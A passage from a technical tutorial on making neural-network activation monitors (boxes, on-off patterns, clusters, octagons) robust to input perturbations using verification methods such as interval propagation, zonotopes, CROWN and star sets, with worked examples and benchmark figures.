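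In the earlier image example with 55% positive gradients, the plain sum was 10 and the sum of absolute values was 100. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the structured bound is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, while the unstructured one is 6.0. The noise term contributes two thirds of the structured bound, even though the noise is a fifth the size of the brightness shift.

These formulas only approximate the movement, so the guarantee still needs sound bounds from a verifier. Brightness is easy to include because the first layer is a weighted sum, so the verifier can treat $b$ as one additional input whose weight into each first-layer neuron is the sum of that neuron's pixel weights. Contrast works the same way if the builder models it as multiplying the recorded image by $1 + a$, since the result is linear in $a$. These linear models fail when pixels clip, because a pixel that is already white cannot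 get brighter.

The guarantee then covers a new image if some training image, after an allowed shift $b$, matches it to within $\Delta$ in every pixel. This is much broader than requiring a match without the shift, but it still doesn't cover images in which a vehicle has moved.

Camera motion also has few parameters, but the competition's MetaRoom benchmark gives the verifiers a separate interval for each of 5,376 pixel values. The benchmark is based on camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the intervals also include combinations of pixel values that no camera movement produces. Three verifiers nevertheless solved 99 of the 100 cases.

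Another benchmark keeps the structure by placing an image-generating network in front of a digit classifier. The verifier changes a few of the generator's inputs, which shears the digit, and checks the classifier's response. Ladner and colleagues report that six verifiers solved all 72 cases. A builder could use the same method for changes with no simple formula, such as rain, but the guarantee would hold only for images the generator can produce.

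### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation gives every neuron a lower and an upper value and computes them one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, it uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight to get the lowest possible result, and the opposite ends to get the highest. If input $i$ can move by $\rho_i$ either way, the sum can therefore move by

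$$\sum_i |w_i| \rho_i$$

either way. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the method simply applies it to both ends. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

Consider point B of the running example, at (0.8, 0.5), with $\Delta = 0.05$ at the input.

| Quantity | Interval propagation | Values that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ | [0.2, 0.4] | [0.2, 0.4] |
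| $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$ | [1.2, 1.4] | [1.2, 1.4] |
| $z_1 = h_2 - h_1$ | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.9, 1.1] |
| $z_2 = h_1 + h_2$ | [1.4, 1.8] | [1.5, 1.7] |

The bounds are exact after one layer but twice as wide as necessary after two. $z_1$ can reach 1.2 only if $h_2 = 1.4$, which requires $x_1 = 0.85$, and $h_1 = 0.2$, which requires $x_1 = 0.75$. $x_1$ cannot have both values at once, but the intervals no longer show that $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same inputs.

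The same happens at A and C, so each monitored neuron appears to move by 0.2 instead of 0.1. The robust box is then [0.4, 1.2] by [1.4, 2.2] instead of the exact [0.5, 1.1] by [1.5, 2.1], and its area is 0.64 instead of 0.36.

The effect is worse for the on-off monitor. Both of B's intervals now cross the thresholds used before, 0.95 for $z_1$ and 1.75 for $z_2$. Both bits become "don't care", so B alone adds all four patterns to the record and the monitor can never warn. With exact bounds, the monitor still rejected the pattern 11.

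Some monitors in Cheng's race-track test hardly ever raised a warning. They may have had this problem, but Cheng does not report how wide the interval bounds were.

The excess width can grow rapidly with depth. If a network repeated the example's two layers five times, with biases that kept every neuron active, the true movement would be 32 times the input change, but the interval bounds would allow 1,024 times. The bounds would therefore be 32 times too wide after ten layers. Real networks have less regular weights, so the excess grows at a different rate, but by the same mechanism.

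A brightness shift alone avoids the problem in this example. It leaves $x_1 - x_2$ unchanged, so $h_1$ stays at 0.3 and only $h_2$ varies. Interval propagation then gives the exact bounds for B, because it never combines two neurons whose values vary.

### Zonotopes and linear bounds

A zonotope tracks how values depend on the same inputs by writing each value as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \dots$, each ranging from −1 to 1. Finkbeiner and colleagues illustrate the benefit by subtracting a quantity from itself. Interval arithmetic gives [2, 6] − [2, 6] = [−4, 4], but writing the quantity as $4 + 2\varepsilon_1$ makes the terms cancel and gives the correct result, zero.

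For point B, the inputs are

$$x_1 = 0.8 + 0.05\varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.5 + 0.05\varepsilon_2.$$

Both first-layer neurons stay active, so

$$h_1 = 0.3 + 0.05\varepsilon_1 - 0.05\varepsilon_2, \qquad h_2 = 1.3 + 0.05\varepsilon_1 + 0.05\varepsilon_2,$$

and the monitored neurons are

$$z_1 = h_2 - h_1 = 1.0 + 0.1\varepsilon_2, \qquad z_2 = h_1 + h_2 = 1.6 + 0.1\varepsilon_1.$$

These give the exact ranges [0.9, 1.1] and [1.5, 1.7]. Doing the same for A and C recovers the exact robust box, and an on-off monitor built from that box can warn.

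Zonotopes become approximate when a neuron's range crosses zero, because ReLU then bends the set. Suppose the value before ReLU is $v$, with a range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$. The usual solution is to replace ReLU with a sloping band that contains its graph:

$$\lambda v + \mu + \mu\varepsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \quad \mu = -\frac{\lambda l}{2}.$$

The new symbol represents the position within the band. At a single neuron, the band can give looser limits than an interval. For a range of [−0.1, 0.3], the band extends down to −0.075, although ReLU cannot output a negative number. Both methods are sound, so the builder can run both and keep the tighter limit for each neuron.

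The computation and memory required depend on the number of symbols. With independent noise in 100,000 pixels, the calculation starts with 100,000 symbols and must carry them all through the network. A brightness shift alone starts with one. In both cases, each neuron whose bounds span zero adds another symbol. Merging symbols saves memory and keeps the bounds sound, but makes them looser.

Linear bound propagation works from the monitored neuron back towards the input, so the amount of computation depends less on the number of pixels. For $z_1 = h_2 - h_1$, it substitutes the formulas for $h_1$ and $h_2$, obtains $2x_2$, and then inserts the range of $x_2$. At a ReLU whose input range crosses zero, it bounds the graph with one straight line above and one below. CROWN and DeepPoly are two well-known versions, and auto_LiRPA is a widely used library for such calculations.

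According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), one backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient calculation. But the lines bounding each ReLU depend on the range of its input, and computing those ranges takes further passes. For a network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, *Certified but Private* (2026) puts CROWN's total at $O(m^2n^3)$ operations, whereas interval propagation needs only about $mn^2$. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a compromise called CROWN-IBP, which takes the inner ranges from interval propagation and makes a single backward pass from the neurons of interest.

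### Star sets

A star set also consists of a centre and multiples of fixed directions, but it can restrict the multipliers with linear inequalities. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a verification tool built on star sets, defines one by an anchor $c$, directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and a constraint given by $P$ and $q$. The set contains the points

$$c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k \quad \text{with} \quad P\alpha \le q.$$

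A zonotope is a star set in which each multiplier ranges independently from −1 to 1. The inequalities allow a star set to handle ReLU exactly. If a neuron's range crosses zero, the method splits the set in two, adds the inequality "this neuron is at most zero" to one part and "at least zero" to the other, and continues with both.

An input D at (0.5, 0.5), again with $\Delta = 0.05$, shows the difference. Its $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, so the input to the first ReLU crosses zero.

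| Method | Range of $z_1$ | Range of $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | [0.80, 1.10] | [0.90, 1.20] |
| Zonotope | [0.85, 1.10] | [0.90, 1.15] |
| Star set with splitting | [0.90, 1.10] | [0.90, 1.10] |

In the part where $x_1 \ge x_2$, the network computes $z_1 = 2x_2$ and $z_2 = 2x_1$. In the other part, $h_1$ is zero and both monitored neurons equal $x_1 + x_2$. Every value lies between 0.9 and 1.1 in both parts, so the combined range is exact.

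Splitting takes a lot of computation, because 20 neurons that cross zero can produce up to about a million parts. Finding the highest or lowest value of a monitored neuron in each part also requires solving a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, so 84 monitored neurons require 168 linear programs per part. Star-set tools therefore also include approximate methods that keep a single set and add inequalities around the ReLU graph. For D, the standard approximation gives the same ranges as the zonotope.

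### Moving the perturbation to a later layer

If the perturbation is applied at a later layer, the bounds pass through fewer layers. In the running example, applying $\Delta = 0.05$ at the first hidden layer leaves only one layer, so even interval propagation gives the exact box [0.5, 1.1] by [1.5, 2.1].

Using a method that needs less computation at the later layer does not give the same protection, because an input change of 0.05 in each coordinate can move $h_1$ by 0.1. To cover every such change, the builder would have to set $\Delta = 0.1$ at the hidden layer. The box then becomes [0.4, 1.2] by [1.4, 2.2], the same loose box that interval propagation gave from the input.

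If the perturbation layer comes directly before the monitored layer, the robust monitor reduces to something simpler. Before ReLU, neuron $j$ moves by at most

$$\Delta \sum_i |w_{ji}|$$

for every training input, since the weights are fixed. The robust box is then a plain box with a fixed margin for each neuron, and the builder can read the margins off the weights without bounding any training input. The only complication is that ReLU cuts off whatever part of the margin lies below zero. Perturbation bounds that differ between inputs only appear when there is at least one non-linear step between the two layers.

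Choosing a later layer lets the builder measure real disturbances after much of the noise has cancelled out. The builder can pass pairs of repeated frames through the network, record how much each neuron's value changes at the perturbation layer, and set a separate limit $\Delta_i$ for each neuron. The proof of the guarantee works unchanged with separate limits.

Like any $\Delta$ at a hidden layer, these limits have no direct physical meaning, and anyone who retrains the network has to measure them again.

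If the monitor must tolerate a stated change in pixel values, the builder has to apply the perturbation at the input and use a bounding method tight enough for the network's depth. If the aim is to reduce false alarms from ordinary noise, applying the perturbation at a later layer, with measured limits, will usually widen the box much less.

### What current verifiers can handle

The competition is a good guide to what verifiers can do, although its task differs from the one here. Most verifiers return a verdict instead of a range. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, which takes a network, an input region, a proposed set of outputs and a time limit, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It combines linear bounds with repeated splitting of the problem. Finding a neuron's limit this way requires running the verifier several times with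 different proposed limits, so a library such as auto_LiRPA, which returns the bounds themselves, is more convenient.

In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds per case. On two CIFAR-100 image classifiers, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, it solved 160 of 200 cases within 100 seconds each. It also solved all 18 cases for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, with an average limit of 20 minutes. Some of the VGG-16 cases change only one pixel, so this result is little evidence of how well the tool handles noise across the whole image.

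A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple, which proved 544 statements compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, indicates how much linear bounds can prove without splitting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because the organisers of three image benchmarks had removed cases that plain linear bounds could prove. A robust monitor also doesn't need a yes-or-no proof for each input, so bounds slightly too loose to prove a statement may still give a usable box.

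The size of network that can be bounded without splitting has grown quickly. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, which prepares the calculation once for a given network architecture and reuses it for every input. This suits a monitor, which needs bounds for many inputs to one network. Scepter ran DeepPoly on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any other DeepPoly program in the comparison finished had about 968,000 neurons. On networks that both could handle, Scepter was on average 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA.

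These tests show that the calculation finishes, but they don't show that the bounds are tight enough for a monitor. On a deep network, even linear bounds can be so wide that the resulting box accepts nearly every input.

### Time for a whole training set

A robust monitor needs bounds for every recorded input, so even a few seconds per input adds up. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes Neuton, the system on which Scepter builds, and gives times for batches of ten inputs. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) gives times for a small controller with 27 input variables and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The last column of the table below scales these times to 60,000 inputs.

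| Network and method | Time per input | 60,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuton's first test network, interval propagation | 0.003 s | 3 minutes |
| Neuton's first test network, DeepPoly | 0.033 s | 33 minutes |
| A more demanding network in the same tests, interval propagation | 0.011 s | 11 minutes |
| The same demanding network, DeepPoly | 3.45 s | 58 hours |
| Small controller, zonotopes (CORA) | 0.19 s | 3 hours |
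| Small controller, star sets (NNV) | 18.6 s | 13 days |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers, α,β-CROWN at its time limit | 100 s | 69 days |

The rows come from different machines and tasks, so they only show orders of magnitude. On the small controller, for example, the star-set tool computed bounds in 360 directions, while the zonotope tool propagated a single set. Scepter was on average at least 11.9 times faster than Neuton for every method tested. A speed-up of that size would cut the 58 hours to about five.

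Builders of box monitors can save much of this time, because only the most extreme bounds set the limits of the box. For the maximum of one neuron, the procedure is:

1. Compute a cheap upper bound for every training input.
2. Sort the inputs by this bound, highest first.
3. Run the tighter method on the inputs in that order and keep the highest result so far.
4. Stop when the next cheap bound is no higher than that result.

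No remaining input can raise the maximum, so running the tighter method on every input would give the same limit. In the running example, interval propagation gives upper bounds for $z_1$ of 1.2 for B, 1.0 for A and 0.8 for C. The tighter method gives 1.1 for B, which exceeds the bounds for A and C, so one calculation with the tighter method is enough instead of three. If interval propagation gives extremely loose bounds, the procedure saves little computation, and CROWN-IBP may be a better first step.

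For an on-off monitor, the builder needs the tighter method only where a cheap bound crosses a threshold. Elsewhere the bit is already certain.

The builder also has to check that the tool produces proofs. SobolBox, another entry in the competition, can report that a statement holds after a search that doesn't prove it, and one mode of NNV gives only probabilistic guarantees. Programming errors and rounding can also invalidate a guarantee that is mathematically correct. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for one of the leading verifiers and 1 for α,β-CROWN. A simple test, which can reveal errors but not rule them out, is to apply thousands of random allowed perturbations to some training inputs and confirm that every feature vector stays within its bounds.

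### Training a network that is easier to bound

If the bounds are too loose, the builder can change the network instead of the bounding method. Certified training includes worst-case bounds in the training objective, so the network learns weights that let a fast method compute tight bounds. It typically adds a penalty based on the range of outputs computed by interval propagation, which discourages weights that make the intervals grow.

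Certified training lowers accuracy, and the loss grows with the perturbation size. The competition included CIFAR-10 networks trained with a recent form of it. One architecture, trained for changes of 2/255 per pixel, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% stayed correct under every such change. When the same architecture was trained for 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. The competition report gives no figure for this architecture with normal training, but ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

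Few builders would accept such a loss just to improve a monitor. Certified training makes more sense if the network itself has to resist perturbations. It will then probably tighten the monitor's bounds too, but this is not guaranteed, because the training objective concerns the output layer and the monitor reads an earlier one.

Another approach limits how fast the network's values can change. If no monitored neuron can move by more than $K$ times the largest change in any input coordinate, its perturbation bounds are simply

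$$[v_j - K\Delta,\; v_j + K\Delta].$$

The number $K$ is a Lipschitz constant, and some training methods keep it small by restricting the weights. The builder then needs no verifier, and the robust box is a plain box with a fixed margin of $K\Delta$. But many of these methods limit how much a neuron's value changes relative to the Euclidean length of the perturbation. A change of 0.01 in each of 100,000 pixels has a Euclidean length of about 3.2, so a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1 still allows the value to change by about 3.2. Restricting the weights can also limit what the network learns, so its accuracy needs checking.

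*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) restricts the architecture so that interval propagation returns the same set as the paper's own specialized method. This could remove the need for bounds that require heavy computation, but only if the builder can choose the architecture from the start.

### Calibrating on worst-case scores

A robust monitor's guarantee covers only new inputs within $\Delta$ of a recorded one, which excludes almost every frame from a moving camera. Combining perturbation bounds with conformal calibration gives a guarantee that also covers new scenes.

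Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, developed the combination for networks that output a set of likely answers. It carries over to a monitor directly. Ordinary calibration computes, for each held-out input, the smallest enlargement factor at which the box accepts it. The robust version uses the smallest factor at which the box accepts every allowed perturbation of that input. With perturbation bounds $l_j$ and $u_j$, and a plain box with midpoints $c_j$ and half-widths $h_j$, a sound value is

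$$s^{\top}(x) = \max_j \frac{\max(u_j - c_j,\; c_j - l_j)}{h_j} - 1.$$

The builder sorts these worst-case scores and picks the enlargement factor by the same rank as before. If the held-out inputs and the next undisturbed input are exchangeable, and a disturbance then changes each coordinate of that next input by at most $\Delta$, the monitor warns on the disturbed input with probability at most $\alpha$, even if an adversary chose the disturbance. The bound holds because the disturbed input's score cannot exceed the worst-case score of its undisturbed version, and that worst-case score is equally likely to take any rank among the held-out worst-case scores.

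The new input doesn't have to resemble any particular training image. The method also needs bounds only for the held-out inputs. With 999 held-out inputs, the slow DeepPoly example in the table would take about 1 hour instead of 58 hours.

Loose bounds still make the monitor less sensitive. In the running example, a held-out input at (0.85, 0.45) has the feature vector (0.9, 1.7), which lies inside the plain box with a score of −0.5. With exact bounds for $\Delta = 0.05$, its worst-case score is 0, so the box needs no enlargement. With interval propagation, the worst-case score is 0.5, so the box would have to grow by half to accept every feature vector within the bounds.

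Jeary and colleagues also describe a version that leaves calibration unchanged and computes bounds during operation. A monitor using it would warn only if every input within $\Delta$ of the current one would exceed the ordinary threshold. The guarantee is the same, but at 10 frames per second the monitor must compute the bounds within a tenth of a second. Interval propagation can be that fast, unlike the slower methods in the table.

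In their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the sets of answers contained the correct one more often than the target required. A monitor with the equivalent problem would have a false-alarm rate below $\alpha$ and more missed detections than necessary. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks that limit how fast the output can change with the input for the same purpose.

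For ordinary sensor noise, it is simpler to add realistic noise to the held-out images and calibrate on the noisy copies, which requires no perturbation bounds. If the noise in operation has the same distribution, the usual conformal guarantee applies to the noisy inputs. Since most random noise cancels out, this typically widens the box far less than a worst-case bound would. The held-out images already contain the camera's normal noise, so the builder should add only the extra noise expected in operation, for example in dim light. Worst-case scores are worth using when the builder can state a limit on the disturbance but cannot simulate it, or when someone may deliberately try to trigger false alarms.

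## Reshaping the accepted region to keep unfamiliar inputs out

Widening the accepted region adds space where the monitor misses unfamiliar inputs, and this added space grows very quickly with the number of neurons. In the running example, perturbation bounds made each side of the box 1.5 times as long, so its area grew by a factor of 2.25. With $d$ neurons, the same widening multiplies the volume by $1.5^d$, which is about 11 million for 40 neurons and 600 trillion for 84. Even a 10% increase per side multiplies the volume by about 3,000 for 84 neurons. The number of training inputs stays the same, so nearly all the added volume contains none of them.

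Volume overstates the risk, because unfamiliar inputs don't spread evenly over this space and the network may never produce most of the vectors in it. But a builder rarely knows in advance where unfamiliar inputs will land, so it makes sense to leave out any space the robust monitor's guarantee doesn't need. The guarantee only requires the region to contain every training input's perturbation bounds, so the builder can remove the other two thirds of the robust box in the example.

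### Safety proofs that start from the region

Cheng and colleagues, who studied the driving network, use the box for assume-guarantee verification. Let $R$ be the accepted region, $g$ the part of the network after the monitored layer, and $S$ the set of unsafe outputs. A verifier proves that

$$g(v) \notin S \quad \text{for every } v \in R,$$

and in operation the monitor warns whenever the feature vector lies outside $R$. Every input therefore leads to a safe output or a warning.

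A larger $R$ makes the statement harder to prove. Suppose the network in the running example outputs $z_1 + z_2$, and values above 3.1 are unsafe. In the plain box, the sum is at most 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.0, so the proof succeeds. In the robust box, it can reach 1.1 + 2.1 = 3.2, so the proof fails. No allowed perturbation of A, B or C gives more than 3.0, so the failure comes entirely from the empty upper-right corner of the box. A builder who widens the region after the proof has to run the verifier again.

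Cheng and colleagues could prove that the driving network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there, and they suspect the main reason is a limitation of the network. Even tight boxes were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between adjacent neurons. In the running example, $z_2 - z_1$ runs from 0.6 to 1.2 over the training points, while the plain box allows up to 1.4, at its empty corner (0.6, 2.0). Limiting the difference to the recorded range excludes that corner.

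These extra limits take little memory, since a layer of 84 neurons needs only 166 more numbers. In a robust monitor, the builder can treat each difference as an additional neuron and compute perturbation bounds for it. The order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so pairs whose values rise and fall together are probably a better choice than neighbouring pairs.

### One box per cluster

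A more common remedy is to divide the feature vectors into clusters and give each cluster its own box. The monitor raises no alarm if any box contains the new feature vector. Henzinger and colleagues cluster each class separately with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that the vectors lie close to their nearest centre. On MNIST, clustering took 159 seconds, much longer than building the boxes, but it only has to run once.

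In the running example, A and C are close together and B is further away. With $\Delta = 0.05$, the clusters {A, C} and {B} give these robust boxes:

| Cluster | Range of $z_1$ | Range of $z_2$ | Area | Largest $z_1 + z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | [0.5, 0.9] | [1.7, 2.1] | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| {B} | [0.9, 1.1] | [1.5, 1.7] | 0.04 | 2.8 |

The accepted area falls from 0.36 to 0.20, and the safety proof that failed on the single robust box succeeds on both of these.

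The robust guarantee still holds after clustering. If a new input lies within $\Delta$ of a training input $x$, its feature vector lies within the perturbation bounds of $x$, and those bounds lie wholly inside the box of the cluster that contains $x$. That box accepts the new input, so the monitor raises no alarm. This is true however the builder chose the clusters, provided the monitor checks every box. If it checked only the box with the nearest centre, a perturbation could move the feature vector closer to another centre and cause a false alarm.

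The tightest choice is one box per training input. In the example, this reduces the area to 0.12, the minimum the guarantee allows with boxes this size. For 60,000 inputs and 84 neurons, the boxes take about 40 megabytes at four bytes per number, and a check can require up to 10 million comparisons. A graphics processor can handle that, but the monitor would warn on almost every new scene, because hardly any new input lies within the perturbation bounds of any training input.

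Smaller clusters cause the same problem to a lesser degree. The rates below come from applying the earlier formula for sampling alarms to a class of 6,000 training inputs on a layer of 84 independent neurons, with plain boxes and new inputs from the same source. They assume that no other cluster's box accepts the input.

| Clusters | Inputs per cluster | New inputs outside their cluster's box |
|---|---|---|
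| 1 | 6,000 | 2.8% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 15.5% |
| 60 | 100 | 81% |

Correlated neurons, overlapping boxes and the margins added by perturbation bounds would lower these rates, but boxes built from clustered data will usually still need widening. Conformal calibration can also set the enlargement factor here, using as each input's score the smallest factor at which at least one box accepts it. Very small clusters need a fixed margin or perturbation bounds first, because a box around a single feature vector has zero width and scaling it has no effect.

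There is also a geometric reason for clustering. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that, among inputs that turn on the same ReLU neurons, a box at the monitored layer corresponds to a set of linear inequalities on the input. A, B and C turn on the same neurons, so their plain box accepts exactly the inputs with $x_1$ between 0.8 and 1.0 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. A box that covers inputs with different on-off patterns has no such simple description. In a two-dimensional example, they therefore grouped training inputs with identical patterns, merged the groups into 30 clusters by Hamming distance, and built a box for each cluster.

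### Measuring how much space the clusters save

Henzinger and colleagues add clusters until the next one brings little improvement. Let $I_k$ be the sum of squared distances from the feature vectors to their cluster means when there are $k$ clusters. The procedure stops when

$$1 - \frac{I_{k+1}}{I_k} < \tau,$$

so a smaller threshold $\tau$ gives more clusters. Wu and colleagues, in their work on resolution boxes, argue that this leaves the effect of $\tau$ on the accepted region unclear. They measure the effect with clustering coverage, roughly the share of the single large box that the cluster boxes take up.

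For $N$ feature vectors, a grid divides each side of the large box, except those of zero length, into $N$ equal parts. The coverage is the fraction of grid cells that at least one cluster box touches.

Their example has five feature vectors in two clusters, one with (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5), the other with (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The large box is [0.1, 1.0] by [0.2, 1.0], and the grid has 5 × 5 = 25 cells, each 0.18 wide and 0.16 high. The first cluster has the box [0.1, 0.2] by [0.5, 1.0]. This box is one cell wide and touches four rows, so it covers 4 cells. The second cluster has the box [0.6, 1.0] by [0.2, 0.3], which touches three columns and one row and covers 3 cells. The coverage is

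$$\frac{4 + 3}{25} = 0.28.$$

The true share of the area is only 0.125, because a cell counts in full even if a box covers just part of it.

For a side of the large box that runs from $a$ to $b$, a cluster box from $a'$ to $b'$ touches

$$\left\lceil \frac{N(b'-a)}{b-a} \right\rceil - \left\lfloor \frac{N(a'-a)}{b-a} \right\rfloor$$

cells. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the wrong order and can give negative numbers.) Multiplying these counts over all the sides gives the number of cells for one box. Counting the cells of many overlapping boxes exactly would take too long, so Wu and colleagues use two estimates. Adding up all the boxes gives an upper limit, and subtracting the overlap of every pair gives a lower one. On MNIST the two limits differed by less than 0.1%.

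Coverage is most useful on small layers, because on a large layer it can be tiny even when the boxes are wide for each neuron. The published MNIST results are for the output layer, which has ten neurons. A cluster box that spans 80% of the range of every neuron has a true volume share of about 11% on such a layer, but less than one hundred-millionth on a layer of 84 neurons.

To see how $\tau$ affects detection, Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for an MNIST network, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve values of $\tau$. Building them took 2,473 seconds. The tests used 10,000 new digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. With few clusters, the output-layer monitors rarely warned on digits but missed many of the clothing pictures. More clusters improved detection, and in most cases the number of accepted digits began to fall only when $\tau$ dropped below about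 0.1.

This suggests that a builder can often remove a lot of empty space before false alarms increase, though clothing is an easy test for a digit network and the images had no added noise. Changing $\tau$ made no difference for the digits 3, 5, 6 and 9, so Wu and colleagues recommend choosing it separately for each class. The best layer was the output layer for MNIST, but usually the fourth from the end for a network trained on clothing.

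### A second record for wrong predictions

The same monitor keeps two records per class, one from training inputs that the network correctly assigned to the class and one from inputs that it assigned there by mistake. It uses the records of the predicted class and gives one of three verdicts:

- "accept" if only the correct record contains the feature vector,
- "uncertain" if both records contain it,
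- "reject" in all other cases.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect of clustering with a small network. The inputs correctly assigned to class 1 have feature vectors (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). The two inputs wrongly assigned to class 1 have (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the correct vectors would contain the box around the wrong ones, so the monitor would label everything in the smaller box uncertain. With two clusters, the correct vectors get a lower and an upper box, neither of which overlaps the box around the wrong ones, so the monitor rejects every vector in that box. It also rejects a new input at (0.58, 0.56), which lies between the clusters and which the single box would have accepted.

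A large number of uncertain verdicts can mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the network does not separate right from wrong predictions at that layer. Adding clusters helps distinguish the two causes. In most of the MNIST tests, uncertain verdicts were absent or disappeared as the clusters became smaller. Wu and colleagues warn that they can also disappear because some clusters contain only one vector, which makes the boxes useless. The record of wrong predictions was also small, because the network classified 99.76% of its training images correctly, leaving only about 144 mistakes to divide among ten classes.

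When the correct record includes perturbation bounds, the monitor is guaranteed never to reject a new input that lies within $\Delta$ of a correctly classified training input if the network predicts the same class for both. It may still label the new input uncertain, so a system that treats "uncertain" as an alarm can have false alarms on slightly perturbed inputs. Using plain boxes for the wrong record keeps its overlap with the correct record small.

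### Patterns with several intervals per neuron

On-off patterns exclude empty combinations of values without any clustering, but they ignore how large a value is. Cheng proposes a finer version that stores two bits per neuron. It uses three thresholds $c_1 < c_2 < c_3$:

| Code | Value of the neuron |
|---|---|
| 00 | $v \le c_1$ |
| 01 | $c_1 < v < c_2$ |
| 10 | $c_2 \le v \le c_3$ |
| 11 | $v > c_3$ |

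For each neuron, the robust version stores every code whose interval overlaps the perturbation bounds. It then adds every combination of these codes to the record.

In the running example, suppose the thresholds are 0.45, 0.95 and 1.15 for $z_1$, and 1.45, 1.75 and 2.15 for $z_2$. With $\Delta = 0.05$, A has the codes {01} and {10}, B has {01, 10} and {01}, and C has {01} and {01, 10}. The record contains the patterns 01 10, 01 01 and 10 01. The next table compares this monitor with the robust box and with the robust on-off monitor that has thresholds 0.95 and 1.75.

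| Feature vector | Robust box | Robust on-off monitor | Robust two-bit monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.06, 1.56), a slight change to B | silent | silent | silent |
| (1.0, 2.0), a combination not seen in training | silent | warns | warns |
| (0.8, 4.0), an extreme value | warns | silent | warns |

The older box and on-off monitors are both special cases of this one. For a box, Cheng sets $c_2$ and $c_3$ to the recorded minimum and maximum and $c_1$ to $-\infty$, so that every training value has the code 10. For an on-off monitor, he sets $c_1$ to $-\infty$ and $c_3$ to $\infty$ and uses $c_2$ as the threshold. This fails for ReLU outputs with a threshold of zero, because an inactive neuron, whose value is exactly zero, gets the same code 10 as an active one. Using $c_1$ as the threshold and setting the other two to $\infty$ avoids the problem.

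A binary decision diagram can store the sets compactly. In Cheng's example, three neurons have the code sets {00, 01}, {01, 10, 11} and {10}, which combine into six patterns. The diagram checks only that the first neuron's leading bit is 0, that the second neuron's bits are not both 0, and that the third neuron's code is 10.

More intervals make the monitor stricter, but they also make each exact pattern rarer and increase sampling alarms. The usual remedy, a Hamming radius, doesn't work well here. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues note that the Hamming distance loses its physical interpretation when a neuron has several bits. The codes 01 and 10 belong to neighbouring intervals but differ in two bits, while 00 and 10 are two intervals apart but differ in only one. A radius of 1 would therefore tolerate a change from 00 to 10 but reject the smaller change from 01 to 10.

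A different code solves this but needs one more bit per neuron. If the four intervals have the codes 000, 001, 011 and 111, the codes for two values differ in as many bits as there are interval boundaries between the values. A radius of 2 then allows one neuron to move by two intervals or two neurons to move by one each.

### Balls and octagons

A builder can also replace the box with another shape. Henzinger and colleagues tried Euclidean balls and octagons on MNIST. A ball contains every vector within a fixed distance of a centre. They found balls too coarse to be effective, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while neurons have ranges of different sizes. Even in the running example, where both ranges are equally wide, the smallest ball around the mean that contains all three points has an area of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the plain box.

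An octagon is a box with additional limits on the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. In the running example, the robust octagon limits $z_1 + z_2$ to [2.2, 3.0] and $z_2 - z_1$ to [0.4, 1.4]. These limits cut three corners off the robust box and reduce its area from 0.36 to 0.30. Using two cluster boxes instead reduces the area to 0.20.

For 40 neurons, an octagon checks 1,600 ranges where a box checks 40. Each additional range can expose an unfamiliar input but can also cause a false alarm. In the MNIST test, octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes on four layers took 2 seconds, detected more unfamiliar digits and gave fewer false alarms. This suggests that a builder with computing time to spare should monitor more layers before trying octagons. The test doesn't show that boxes are better on a given layer, because they had information from three more layers. Recording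 the differences between selected pairs of neurons, as Cheng and colleagues did, is a compromise that adds some of the octagon's limits.

### Corners without training data

Another approach keeps the box and deals with its emptiest parts. Cheng and colleagues define a corner as the part of a box where every neuron is within a small distance $\delta_j$ of its minimum or maximum. A corner is supported if it contains the feature vector of at least one training input. On a large layer, almost all corners are unsupported, so the builder has to choose which ones to deal with first.

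Their method gives priority to corners that are far from all training data. It codes each neuron's value with several bits, such as 000 near the minimum, 111 near the maximum, and 001 or 011 for the lower and upper half of the space between. It then finds the corners in four steps:

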